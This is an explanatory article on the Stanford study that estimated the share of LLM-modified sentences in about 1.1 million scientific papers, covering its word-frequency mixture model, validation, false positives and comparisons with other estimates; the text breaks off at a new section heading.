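# The Stanford study of AI-written text in 1.1 million scientific papers

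## What is the Stanford study, and what did it report?

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in scientific papers was written or rewritten by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2025 and drew on 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. It estimated that by the end of that period, LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 19.6% in computer science introductions. The figures for mathematics were much lower.

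An LLM learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce new text, one word or part of a word at a time. It can turn rough notes into a finished paragraph or make an existing paragraph smoother. The technology reached the general public on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Stanford team treats papers from before that date as human writing and compares later papers with them.

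Most of the papers are preprints, which researchers post online before or without peer review, in which other specialists check a manuscript. The preprints come from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and bioRxiv, its counterpart in biology. The remaining papers come from the Nature portfolio, a group of journals that includes *Nature*. The team worked mainly with each paper's abstract, a short summary at the top, and its introduction, which lays out the problem and earlier work on it.

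Weixin Liang, a computer scientist, and Yaohui Zhang, an electrical engineer, led the work as equal first authors. James Zou, who teaches biomedical data science, supervised it with Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning. All but one of the fourteen authors had a post at Stanford.

The study measured LLM-modified text, a narrower category than all AI use. It defines this as text "substantially altered by ChatGPT beyond basic orthographic and grammatical corrections", such as a summary of existing writing or prose that the model produced from an outline. Text in which ChatGPT only fixed the spelling is therefore excluded. Much real use falls between these cases, such as asking ChatGPT to make a clumsy passage read better, and "substantially" doesn't set an exact cutoff. The definition concerns only wording, so a sentence can count as LLM-modified even if every idea and result in it came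 from the scientist. It names only ChatGPT, although the team knew that scientists use other models too. They chose ChatGPT because it accounted for more than three-quarters of worldwide web traffic to tools of this kind.

In the study, α (alpha) is the fraction of sentences that LLMs modified. An α of 22.5% could mean that LLMs rewrote every sentence in 22.5% of abstracts and none in the rest, or that they rewrote about two out of nine sentences in each abstract. The share of papers with some LLM-modified text could therefore be anything from about a fifth to all of them.

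### From preprint to news story

The study first appeared on arXiv on 1 April 2024 as *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). That version covered 950,965 papers up to February 2024 and estimated that AI use was highest in computer science, at 17.5% of sentences in abstracts. The first press coverage followed within weeks. *Scientists increasingly using AI* (Connatser, 2024) also reported a separate analysis by Andrew Gray of University College London, who had estimated that AI at least partly wrote 1% or more of all papers from 2023, or some 60,000.

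*Nature Human Behaviour* received the manuscript on 2 May 2024 and accepted it on 19 June 2025. The journal version extends the data by seven months, to September 2024. Over that period, the estimate for computer science abstracts rose from 17.5% to 22.5%.

The study received a second round of coverage when it was published. *One-fifth of computer science papers may include AI content* (Jacobs, 2025) reported on it in *Science*, and a City University of New York blog reposted the article as *New Study* (2025). Zou told *Science* that the early rise in the figures meant "people were very quickly using it right from the start". Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist at the University of Tübingen who had made a similar estimate for biomedical abstracts, praised the statistics but thought the true frequency could be higher, because authors may have begun deleting words that readers associate with AI.

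The study drew a third round of attention in April 2026, when the business magazine Fast Company ran an article on it. Briefly's digest of that article, *How scientists caught AI writing their colleagues' papers*, gives the share of AI-written sentences as 22.5% in computer science, 9.8% in physics and 7.8% in mathematics. These are the study's figures for September 2024, though the journal gives 7.7% for mathematics abstracts. The study covers no papers written after that month, so its newest data were a year and a half old when the Fast Company article appeared. More recent work points to far wider use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) found an excess of LLM-associated vocabulary in 89% of biomedical papers by the end of 2025, though that is a share of papers, not sentences.

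Much of the coverage confused the share of sentences with the share of papers. The headline in *Science* reported a fifth of sentences as a fifth of papers. Stanford made the same mistake in *How Much Research Is Being Written by Large Language Models?* (2024), an interview with Zou from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, which stated that 17.5% of computer science papers had at least some content that AI drafted. Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*, a press notice for the journal version, described the 22% as an increase, when it is the level that the estimate had reached. Reporting the share of sentences as a share of papers probably makes AI use look rarer than it was, because the two are equal only if LLMs rewrote whole abstracts and never parts of them.

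### The 1.1 million papers

More than three-quarters of the collection comes from arXiv, and preprints as a whole make up about 95% of it.

| Source | Preprint version, to February 2024 | Journal version, to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 773,147 | 861,253 |
| bioRxiv | 161,280 | 205,094 |
| Nature portfolio (15 journals) | 16,538 | 55,565 |
| Total | 950,965 | 1,121,912 |

The number of Nature portfolio papers more than tripled between versions. The team never had more than 1,537 abstracts from these journals in any one month, so the seven extra months could have added at most about 11,000 papers. Most of the other 28,000 or so must come from earlier months, which means the two versions use different sets of these papers even for the months they both cover.

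The study covers five arXiv categories: computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics and statistics. Its Nature portfolio set leans toward the life sciences. That set includes *Nature*, *Nature Communications*, seven specialist *Nature* titles (on ecology and evolution, structural and molecular biology, cell biology, human behaviour, immunology, microbiology and biomedical engineering) and six *Communications* journals (on biology, chemistry, physics, materials, medicine, and earth and environment). The study therefore measured papers from *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal that published it. The team had only abstracts from bioRxiv because it could not download the full papers in bulk.

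The study includes no humanities papers and almost no social science papers. Zou explained to Stanford HAI that the team was most interested in computer science, engineering and biomedicine, and that papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and the Nature journals were easy to obtain. The "scientific papers" in the headlines are therefore mostly preprints in technical fields.

The 1.1 million papers are the pool from which Liang and colleagues sampled, so the estimates are less precise than that figure suggests. For each month and category, the team drew a random sample of up to 2,000 papers, or took them all if there were fewer. Computer science, physics and bioRxiv reached 2,000 every month, while statistics averaged 337 abstracts a month and electrical engineering 708. The team used the papers from 2020 to fit its model, so the published curves begin in January 2021. They cover 45 months, over which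 the monthly averages add up to roughly 450,000 abstracts.

Using a sample of 2,000 abstracts is not a great weakness, because they contain many thousands of sentences. If sampling error is the only error, the September 2024 figure for computer science abstracts is between 21.7% and 23.3%. Any larger error would come from the method, and a bigger sample would not remove it.

### Why the team measured whole collections

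The obvious way to find AI-written papers is to look for chatbot text that authors forgot to delete. In March 2024 a paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, an Elsevier journal, became briefly famous because its introduction opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Other papers contain "regenerate response", text from ChatGPT's interface that authors had copied along with the answer, or a remark about the model's "knowledge cutoff". Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom Jacobs interviewed, collects suspected cases in a database named Academ-AI.

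Such phrases are close to proof that an LLM was used in a single paper, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many papers used one. An author who reads the manuscript through once will delete them, so their number depends on how many authors are careless as well as on how many use an LLM. Nobody knows how many are careless, so counting the phrases gives only a minimum.

Another option is a detector, a program that classifies a particular text as AI-generated or human-written. Liang and Zou had good reason to distrust detectors, because they had tested them a year before the preprint. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors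 labeled 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were mislabeled by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

The likely cause is that many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. LLMs tend to choose predictable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But people writing in a second language also tend to use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. Examination essays and American school essays differ in other ways too, so the raw comparison could not by itself show that vocabulary was the cause. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of both sets. When it enriched the word choice of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, so AI editing perversely made the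 detectors more likely to classify the essays as human-written. When it simplified the word choice of the American essays, their rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so newer detectors may do better. But the pattern seems to hold beyond one set of essays. A systematic review of work on medical students, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, compared with 3.2% for native speakers.

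Scientific papers differ from school essays, but there is a hint of the same problem in research writing. Liang and colleagues also looked at 1,574 papers accepted for the 2023 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT existed. Abstracts from authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the rest. The statistical evidence is modest (a p-value of 0.035), and it concerns perplexity rather than verdicts from detectors.

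An error of this kind would ruin a survey of world science. If nobody in two countries had used an LLM, but a detector flagged 5% of the papers from one and 61% from the other, a chart of the results would appear to show a large difference in AI use. The only real difference would be in how people write English.

It was also easy to get AI-written text past the detectors. In the same 2023 study, the team had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then asked it to rewrite them in a more literary style. Detection rates dropped from as high as 100% to at most 13%. With fake scientific abstracts, asking for more technical language cut the best detection rate from 68% to 28%.

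The team used word frequencies to estimate what fraction of the sentences in each month's sample had been modified by LLMs. It didn't have to decide whether any particular paper or author had used an LLM, which Liang and colleagues count as a protection for writers' privacy. The method also suited their aims. They explain in their 2024 preprint that they were less interested in LLM use as rule-breaking by individuals than in the circumstances that might lead scientists to it, such as pressure to publish quickly or the burden of writing in a foreign language.

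## How can AI-written sentences be counted without identifying any of them?

The words "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal" were rare in computer science abstracts from 2010 to 2022, then all four surged in 2023. Liang and colleagues plotted these words because they had the highest log odds ratios, which compare the odds of finding a word in LLM text with the odds of finding it in human text. For their preprint, they also checked introductions and saw the same pattern, but they went back only to 2021 because extracting the full text of so many older papers would have taken too much computing.

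Words go in and out of fashion, so a surge in a word's use doesn't by itself show that LLMs caused it. Zou told Stanford HAI that the team also had LLMs write peer reviews of many papers and compared them with human reviews of the same papers. The words that the LLMs used more than the human reviewers did were also the ones that surged after ChatGPT's release. The comparison comes from an earlier study, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), for which the team developed its method.

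If we know how often people use a word and how often LLMs use it, we can use its frequency in a mixed collection to estimate how much of the text each wrote.

### An estimate from one word

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences, and that it turns up in 1.8% of the sentences in this month's papers. The observed figure has moved 0.8 points up from the human rate, out of the 4 points that separate the human rate from the LLM rate:

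$$\alpha = \frac{1.8 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.2$$

So LLMs wrote 20% of the sentences. This can be checked with 1,000 sentences, 800 written by people and 200 by LLMs. The word appears in 8 of the human sentences (1%) and 10 of the LLM sentences (5%), which makes 18 of the 1,000, or 1.8%.

This calculation doesn't require knowing which sentences came from an LLM, and the word would be a very unreliable way to find out. Of the 18 sentences that contain it, 8 were written by people, and another 190 LLM sentences don't contain it. Treating only those 18 as LLM sentences would put the LLM share at 1.8%, when it is 20%. The estimate corrects for both kinds of mistake by using the known rates of 1% and 5%.

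An estimate based on one word is unreliable, though. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, the word would appear about 180 times, but chance alone could easily make that 155 or 205, so the estimate of α could range from about 14% to 26%. The human rate may also change for reasons unrelated to LLMs. If a new research topic raised it from 1% to 1.2%, the formula would give an α of 5% even if LLMs had written none of the sentences.

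Using thousands of words helps with both problems. Chance makes some words more common and others rarer, so much of the noise cancels out, and a new topic affects only some of the vocabulary. Words that LLMs avoid also help, because they become rarer as α rises. But if human writing style changed in a way that shifted the frequencies of many words in the same direction as LLM use does, adding more words would not fix the error.

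### The full model

With many words, the team needs a rule for combining the evidence, because some words are much more informative than others. It starts from a mixture model, which treats every sentence as a draw from one of two sources:

$$D_\alpha(X) = (1-\alpha)\,P(X) + \alpha\,Q(X)$$

Here $X$ is a sentence, $P(X)$ is its probability in human writing, and $Q(X)$ is its probability in LLM writing. $D_\alpha(X)$ is its probability in the mixed collection, where a fraction $\alpha$ of sentences come from LLMs.

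Nobody can measure $P(X)$ directly, since almost every sentence in a scientific paper is one that no one has written before. Liang and colleagues therefore reduce each sentence to a list of the words it contains. Word order disappears, and a word that occurs twice counts once. The probability of a sentence then becomes a product over the vocabulary:

$$P(X) = \prod_{t \in T} f_t(X), \qquad f_t(X) = \begin{cases} p_t & \text{if } X \text{ contains } t \\ 1-p_t & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

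$T$ is the vocabulary, $t$ is one word in it, and $p_t$ is the share of human sentences that contain that word. Each word contributes one factor, $f_t(X)$, which is $p_t$ if the sentence contains the word and $1-p_t$ if it doesn't. The formula for $Q(X)$ is the same, except that it replaces $p_t$ with $q_t$, the share of LLM sentences that contain the word. The team finds both sets of rates by counting how many sentences contain each word in a collection written by people and in another written by an LLM.

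In the example above, a sentence that contains the word is five times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$ (5% against 1%), and a sentence without it is slightly less probable under $Q$ (95% against 99%). If a sentence contains three such words, the ratios multiply, making it 125 times as probable under $Q$. The other advantage of a large vocabulary is that several weak clues in the same sentence combine into a strong one.

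Multiplying like this is only correct if the words occur independently, meaning that finding "intricate" in a human-written sentence doesn't change the chance of finding "interplay" there. Words in real sentences aren't independent. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* quotes a sentence from a 2023 abstract that contains "comprehensive", "intricate", "interplay" and "pivotal". If two words with a ratio of 5 each always appeared together, the second would add no information, but multiplying would give 25 instead of 5. The model therefore tends to overstate how clearly a sentence belongs to one source or the other. In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues list such simplifications among their sources of error.

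The last step is to find α. The team uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed sentences most probable:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \underset{\alpha \in [0,1]}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big((1-\alpha)\,P(X_i) + \alpha\,Q(X_i)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of sentences in the sample, $X_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, and $\hat{\alpha}$ is the estimate of α. "Arg max" means the value of α at which the sum is largest. The logarithm turns a product of tiny probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute and peaks at the same α. This procedure gives the same 20% as the simple formula if the vocabulary has only one word. With many words, it gives the most weight to those whose human and LLM rates differ most.

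The search covers only values from 0 to 1, so the estimate cannot be negative. If a collection contains no LLM text, any error must be upward, which is one reason to expect small positive estimates even for papers from before ChatGPT.

The formula contains $P(X_i)$ and $Q(X_i)$ for each sentence, so someone could use it to guess where a particular sentence came from. The team doesn't do this and reports only α, so the privacy of individual authors depends partly on that choice. The guesses would often be poor anyway. In the one-word example, a guess that a sentence containing the word came from an LLM would be right only 56% of the time.

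Sentences that are part human and part LLM are a harder problem, because the model treats every sentence as entirely one or the other. Suppose an LLM lightly edited every sentence in a collection and raised the word's frequency from 1% to 2%. The one-word formula would put α at 25%, even though the LLM had changed every sentence. A large vocabulary should distinguish this case somewhat better from one in which the LLM fully rewrote a quarter of the sentences, because fully rewritten sentences would tend to contain several LLM words together. Still, it is safer to read α as the amount of LLM wording, expressed in whole sentences, than as a count of the sentences an LLM touched.

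### How the team made its LLM examples

The human rates are easy to get because many papers predate ChatGPT. The LLM rates require text that is known to come from an LLM and resembles what scientists would write in a paper. Liang and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of giving an LLM a paper's title or some keywords and asking for an abstract, because the LLM would have to make up the results and evidence. The text would then differ from real papers in content as well as style, and the word counts would reflect both differences.

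The researchers took a paragraph from a paper that they knew contained no LLM text, had an LLM reduce it to an outline, and then had the LLM write a full paragraph from the outline. The new paragraph has nearly the same content as the original, so most of the differences in vocabulary should come from the way the LLM writes. The team calls it a counterfactual, meaning the original paragraph as it would have read if an LLM had written it.

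Liang and colleagues print both prompts in their preprint. In the first, they ask the LLM to "reverse-engineer the author's writing process". The LLM must identify the type of section, such as an introduction or methods section, and then turn the text into a list of bullet points that is "not overly condensed". In the second, they ask it to expand the points into "a fully fleshed-out text". Neither prompt specifies a style or tells the LLM to avoid words it uses unusually often.

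The LLM was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (version gpt-3.5-turbo-0125), which the team chose because it was free and therefore available to the most users. They set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to 1.0, so the model picked each word according to its unaltered probabilities. They also left the penalties for repeating words at zero, so the settings did not discourage the LLM from reusing the same vocabulary.

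Some scientists plausibly write from an outline, but this is close to the heavy end of LLM use, because most of the author's original phrasing is gone before the LLM begins the second step. An author who pastes in a finished paragraph and asks for smoother English will probably keep more of the original wording. Kusumegi (2025) used the same version of GPT-3.5 in a similar comparison of word frequencies, but had it rewrite existing abstracts, which is closer to that kind of editing.

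Any procedure for generating examples of LLM text relies on assumptions about how scientists use LLMs. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) describes this as a weakness of every method that needs such examples, and avoids it by comparing each word's frequency with the frequency predicted from earlier years. Tests would be needed to determine how much the choice of prompt affects the Stanford estimates.

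### Choices in fitting the model

The formulas work equally well if $X$ is a whole document rather than a sentence. In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues tested both units on mixtures of known composition and found that they performed similarly. They preferred sentences because they thought few reviewers would have ChatGPT write an entire review, while many might use it for parts of one. With documents as the unit, α would instead be the share of papers in which an LLM wrote a large part of the text, and would not measure how much it wrote in each.

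For peer reviews, the team had used only adjectives, and had removed the technical terms that authors listed as keywords for their papers. Adjectives gave more stable results than other kinds of words, perhaps because they depend more on style and less on topic. For scientific papers, Liang and colleagues switched to the full vocabulary. Adjectives, adverbs and verbs had all done well in their tests on papers, so they had no strong reason to prefer one of them, and using every word kept their own choice of vocabulary from affecting the result. The full vocabulary also gave narrower confidence intervals from the same number of papers. However, it includes nouns and technical terms, whose frequency changes with research topics.

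Separate models for each field reduce that problem. Suppose people use a word in 1.5% of computer science sentences but only 0.5% of mathematics sentences, while LLMs use it in 5% of sentences in both fields. A single model for the two fields might put the human rate at 1%. It would then estimate that LLMs wrote 12.5% of a set of computer science sentences written entirely by people. The team avoided this by fitting a separate model for each field or source, and different ones for abstracts and introductions. There were seven models for abstracts but six for introductions, because the team had no introductions from bioRxiv.

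All of these models use human writing from 2020. The team could have had a larger and more recent sample by including papers from 2021 and most of 2022, which also predate ChatGPT. Leaving them out kept almost two years of papers for testing, in which the share of AI-written sentences was known to be close to zero. These papers show how accurate the model's estimates are when language changes. But the human rates were nearly four years old by September 2024, and if scientists' own vocabulary had changed since 2020, the model could count some of that change as LLM use.

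The team estimated α separately for each month, without smoothing between months, so a steady rise in the published curves comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the model.

The team used the bootstrap to put a margin of error on each estimate. They drew a new sample at random from the existing one, with replacement, so that some items appeared twice and others not at all, and then estimated α again. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates formed the confidence interval. The interval reflects chance variation in that month's sample. It doesn't account for differences between GPT-3.5's writing and that of the LLMs scientists used, because that error would be the same in all 1,000 repetitions.

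In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits the sampling error. If $P$ and $Q$ are exactly right, the limit at a given level of confidence shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so four times as many sentences cut it in half. The theorem is more useful for this scaling than for the limit itself, which can be so loose that the bootstrap is a much better guide to precision. For the one-word example with 10,000 sentences, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate of α is off by no more than 104, although α can't exceed 1.

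### The peer-review study

The team first used the method on peer reviews at AI conferences, and presented the work at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviews were convenient because many AI conferences publish them. Liang and colleagues took about 40,000 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 meetings of ICLR as their human text. For the LLM text, they gave GPT-4 the papers and asked it to review them under the same headings the reviewers had used. They chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because it was the one available when people were writing the reviews the team wanted to measure.

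The adjectives that GPT-4 favored were often words of praise. A sentence from the ICLR 2024 reviews was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable", 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". But the list of the 100 adjectives with the strongest lean toward LLM text also includes "automotive", "continental" and "signatory", which don't look like signs of ChatGPT. The list comes straight from the word counts, with no editing by hand.

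The team applied the model to almost 50,000 reviews from four conferences that took place after ChatGPT's release. Besides ICLR, these were NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, CoRL, which covers robot learning, and EMNLP, which covers language technology. The main estimates use adjectives, but the team repeated the analysis with other kinds of words:

| Conference | Previous year, adjectives | Adjectives | Adverbs | Verbs | Nouns |
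|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 1.6% | 10.6% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 1.9% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| CoRL 2023 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| EMNLP 2023 | no data | 16.9% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 25.5% |

Every version of the method shows a clear rise after ChatGPT wherever there are earlier reviews to compare with. The size of the estimate is much less certain. For the same EMNLP reviews, it is 11.7% with adverbs and 25.5% with nouns, even though the bootstrap intervals never extend more than about 0.6 points either way. Some of the gap comes from different baselines, since nouns already gave 5.8% for CoRL reviews in the year before ChatGPT, but EMNLP has no earlier figure to subtract. The adjective version is probably the most reliable, because it was the most accurate in tests on human and AI text mixed in known proportions, with errors of at most 2.4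 points.

The estimate also depends on the choice of LLM. When the team replaced GPT-4's reviews with ones by GPT-3.5, the estimate for ICLR 2024 rose from 10.6% to 16.3%. The paper prints the same figures for a version that uses whole reviews as the unit. These figures match the GPT-3.5 tests on older reviews but not the whole-review tests, so the whole-review table is probably a copying error.

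For reviews at the 15 Nature portfolio journals, the estimate from a separate model rose from 1.0% shortly before ChatGPT's release to 1.6% afterward. The team treats this as no significant increase. Its margins of error don't quite overlap, so there may have been a small increase, but much smaller than the one at the AI conferences.

The method can also compare groups of reviews, as long as each group is large enough. At ICLR 2024, the estimate was 11.3% for reviews that arrived within three days of the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to the authors in the discussion and 3.6% for those who replied at least four times. It was 6.5% for reviews that contained "et al.", a sign that the reviewer had cited other work, and 12.8% for the rest. These patterns are consistent with hurried or less engaged reviewers using ChatGPT more, but they don't show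 that ChatGPT made anyone less engaged. The team notes that reviewers who used it might have cited less even without it.

The study also tested running a detector on every sentence and counting the sentences it flagged as AI-generated. The true share of LLM sentences in the test mixtures ranged from 0% to 25%, but a detector called RADAR flagged about 99% of sentences in every mixture, and another called Deepfake Text Detect flagged almost none. The best competitor was a classifier that the team built from BERT, an older Google language model, and trained on the same reviews as the study's own method. Its estimate rose with the true share, but when the true share was 25%, the estimate was only 18.8% for ICLR reviews and 13.8% for NeurIPS reviews. As in the one-word example, a classifier that misses many LLM sentences gives too low a count unless someone corrects for the misses.

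The method also needs very little computation. Once the word counts exist, it uses about 68 arithmetic operations on a sentence of typical length, compared with 2.7 billion for the BERT classifier, so it is practical to run on hundreds of thousands of papers.

The two-step procedure for generating LLM text began as a side test in this study. The team wanted to know whether its model could detect ChatGPT use when reviewers wrote their own bullet points and had ChatGPT expand them. It had an LLM reduce human reviews to outlines and expand the outlines into full reviews, then mixed the results with unaltered reviews. The estimates stayed close to the true shares. For scientific papers, the same procedure produced all the LLM examples. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that collects this work, also applies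 the method to consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations.

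## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Liang and colleagues tested their model on mixtures whose composition they knew. They took 3,000 papers from 1 January to 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, and added LLM text so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the sentences. Each mixture contained 30,000 sentences. They did this for abstracts from all seven fields and sources and for introductions from six of them. They also tested versions of the model that used only adjectives, only adverbs or only verbs. All 312 estimates of α were within 3.5 percentage points of the true value.

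The human word rates in the model came from 2020, so scientists' vocabulary had at least a year to change before the first test paper and nearly two years before the last. The model still performed well. The test was easier on the LLM side. The paper describes only one way of producing LLM text, so the LLM sentences in the mixtures presumably came from the same GPT-3.5 outline procedure as the examples used to build the model. The test therefore shows that the model can measure how much of that kind of text a collection contains, but not how well it works on text from another LLM or text generated with different instructions.

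### False positives and the margin of error

Almost no paper from November 2022 can contain ChatGPT text, so the correct α is close to zero, but the estimates for that month ranged from 2.4% to 3.4%. The validation tests gave similar estimates for text with no LLM sentences, and these figures show the method's false positive rate.

| Field or source | November 2022 | September 2024, abstracts | Increase in points |
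|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 20.1 |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 15.1 |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 5.2 |

The increases are calculated on the assumption that the November figures are for abstracts, which the paper implies but doesn't state. False positives could account for about a ninth of the September 2024 estimate for computer science, so they can't explain the rise there. They could account for a third of the estimate for mathematics and slightly more than a third for the Nature portfolio, so the low estimates are much less reliable than the high ones.

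A false positive rate of 2% or 3% is still far lower than the rate for the detectors that labeled most of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Liang and colleagues point out that multilingual scholars wrote a substantial share of the 2022 papers, so a strong bias against them should have raised the estimates for those papers. A bias that affected a small group could still have too little effect on the average to be noticed. The team also accepts that the estimates could become less accurate if the population of authors changes, or if people change how they write for other reasons.

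The team's other main caveat is that the method overestimates α when it is low and underestimates it when it is high. This makes it risky to subtract the same false positive rate from every figure. The team reports that about 19 points of the 22.5% estimate for computer science remain after such a subtraction. It doesn't show the calculation, but subtracting 3.5 points, the limit of the validation error, gives 19, while subtracting the November 2022 figure gives 20.1. Both corrections are probably too large for computer science, because estimates near the top of the tested range tend to be too low already. If the model gave 21.5% for a true share of 25%, which is within the validation error, an estimate of 22.5% would mean a true share of about 26%.

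The published confidence interval for computer science abstracts is 21.7% to 23.3%, or 0.8 points either side of the estimate, but the validation error could be more than four times as large. A range of roughly 19% to 26% is more realistic, and it is right only if the study's examples of LLM text resemble what scientists were actually producing.

The estimates also assume that human vocabulary didn't drift much further after 2022. The newest papers in the study are almost two years younger than the newest test papers. Researchers can't repeat the test on papers from 2024 because they don't know which sentences people wrote unaided. Some drift did happen. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) examined papers on language technology and attributed part of the change in vocabulary to new research topics. For example, "embedding" became rarer and "prompt" more common.

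Technical terms like these should cause little error in the Stanford estimates, because most of them should appear about as often in the LLM examples as in the original paragraphs. Verbs such as "ensure" and "utilize" also became more common, and a change in scientists' own preference for them would cause more error.

### What happens with light editing?

The study's definition of LLM-modified text excludes spelling and grammar corrections, so such corrections should not raise its estimates. To check, the team had an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts from each of the five arXiv categories. This raised the estimates of α by only about 1 point.

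This result fits the definition of α, but it also means that α can be low even when LLM use is very widespread. An LLM had proofread every abstract in that test, so if every computer scientist had used ChatGPT only for proofreading, the estimate for the field would have risen by about one percentage point.

Proofreading and writing from an outline are close to the two extremes of LLM use. Requests to clarify a paragraph, shorten it or translate it from Chinese fall between them, and Liang and colleagues report no test of how much the resulting text adds to α. This gap is serious because a second team, which modeled LLM use as ordinary revision, got a figure twice as high.

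### Why did another team get 35%?

*Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) estimated that about 35% of computer science abstracts on arXiv were in ChatGPT's style. The newest abstracts in that study date from mid-October 2023 to early January 2024. The Stanford preprint's estimate for computer science abstracts in February 2024 was 17.5%, half as large. It should have been slightly higher, because LLM use was rising.

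Geng and Trotta gave GPT-3.5 real abstracts from before ChatGPT with the instruction "Revise the following sentences" and measured how the frequency of each word changed. In computer science, the revision made "is" 14% rarer and "are" 17% rarer, and it doubled the frequency of "significant". They then looked at how far the same words had moved in newly posted abstracts. For a single word, their estimate is a simple ratio:

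$$\eta = \frac{\text{change in real abstracts since ChatGPT}}{\text{change when GPT-3.5 revises an abstract}}$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) corresponds to α in the Stanford study. Suppose "are" had become 6% rarer in real abstracts. Since a revision by GPT-3.5 makes it 17% rarer, η would be 6/17, or about 35%. Geng and Trotta used many words and chose the η that best fit all the changes together. They used different words for each field, favoring common words whose frequency GPT-3.5 changes a lot, and included words that become rarer.

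Now suppose that heavier rewriting made "are" 34% rarer. The same 6% drop in real abstracts would then give an η of 6/34, or about 18%. The 6% and the 34% are invented, but the example shows how two teams could analyze the same papers correctly and get estimates that differ by a factor of two.

The two teams' estimates probably disagree mainly because the teams gave the LLM very different instructions. Both used GPT-3.5, so the choice of LLM can't explain much of the disagreement. The Stanford team had it write from an outline, while the other team had it revise existing text. Writing from an outline keeps less of the original wording, so it takes fewer sentences like the Stanford examples to account for a given change in vocabulary.

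The two teams also use different units. Geng and Trotta describe η as a proportion of abstracts, while α is a proportion of sentences. This probably matters less than it seems, because Geng and Trotta's calculation uses total word counts. Revising half the sentences in every abstract would change those totals about as much as revising every sentence in half the abstracts. The pair write that they are more interested in the density of LLM-style text than in how many people use LLMs.

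A more important statistical difference is how the methods treat light edits. In Geng and Trotta's formula, an edit that shifts word frequencies a tenth as far as a full revision adds a tenth as much to η. The Stanford model compares each whole sentence with human and LLM writing, and its proofreading test suggests that light edits add very little to its estimate.

Geng and Trotta also tested their method on mixtures with up to 50% revised abstracts. It worked well when they used the same prompt throughout. When they produced the test abstracts with a slightly different prompt, "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper", most of the estimates were too high, though the errors were small when the true share was low. Their estimates for real abstracts stayed near zero until 2023, so false positives don't explain the 35%.

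They call their figure, η, a relative value and warn that more precise prompts could push it above 1. A true share of abstracts can't exceed 100%, so η is better understood as an amount of ChatGPT style, measured against one standard revision. α is also better understood this way, but its standard is a paragraph that GPT-3.5 wrote from an outline.

If most authors pasted in a draft and asked for a better version, 35% is probably closer to the share of abstract text that had passed through an LLM. The Stanford figure is more relevant to text that an LLM had changed substantially, though nobody has tested what level on its scale counts as substantial. The two studies agree much more closely on how the fields rank. Geng and Trotta also found the most LLM style in computer science and the least in mathematics, with astrophysics and condensed matter physics in between at roughly 10% to 20%.

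The choice of LLM affects the estimates too, as the Stanford team's peer-review study showed. The estimates also depend on what the LLMs are assumed to have done to the text, as Lee (2026) shows in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*. Lee measured the change in vocabulary in Korean abstracts up to August 2026 and estimated what share of them LLMs must have processed to cause it. The estimate was 77% to 97% if LLMs had drafted the abstracts and 66% to 90% if they had rewritten existing drafts. Polishing alone could not have caused so large a change, even if LLMs had polished every abstract. Lee declares that an AI agent wrote all of the paper's code and English text.

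### Is a shift in vocabulary a measure of LLM use?

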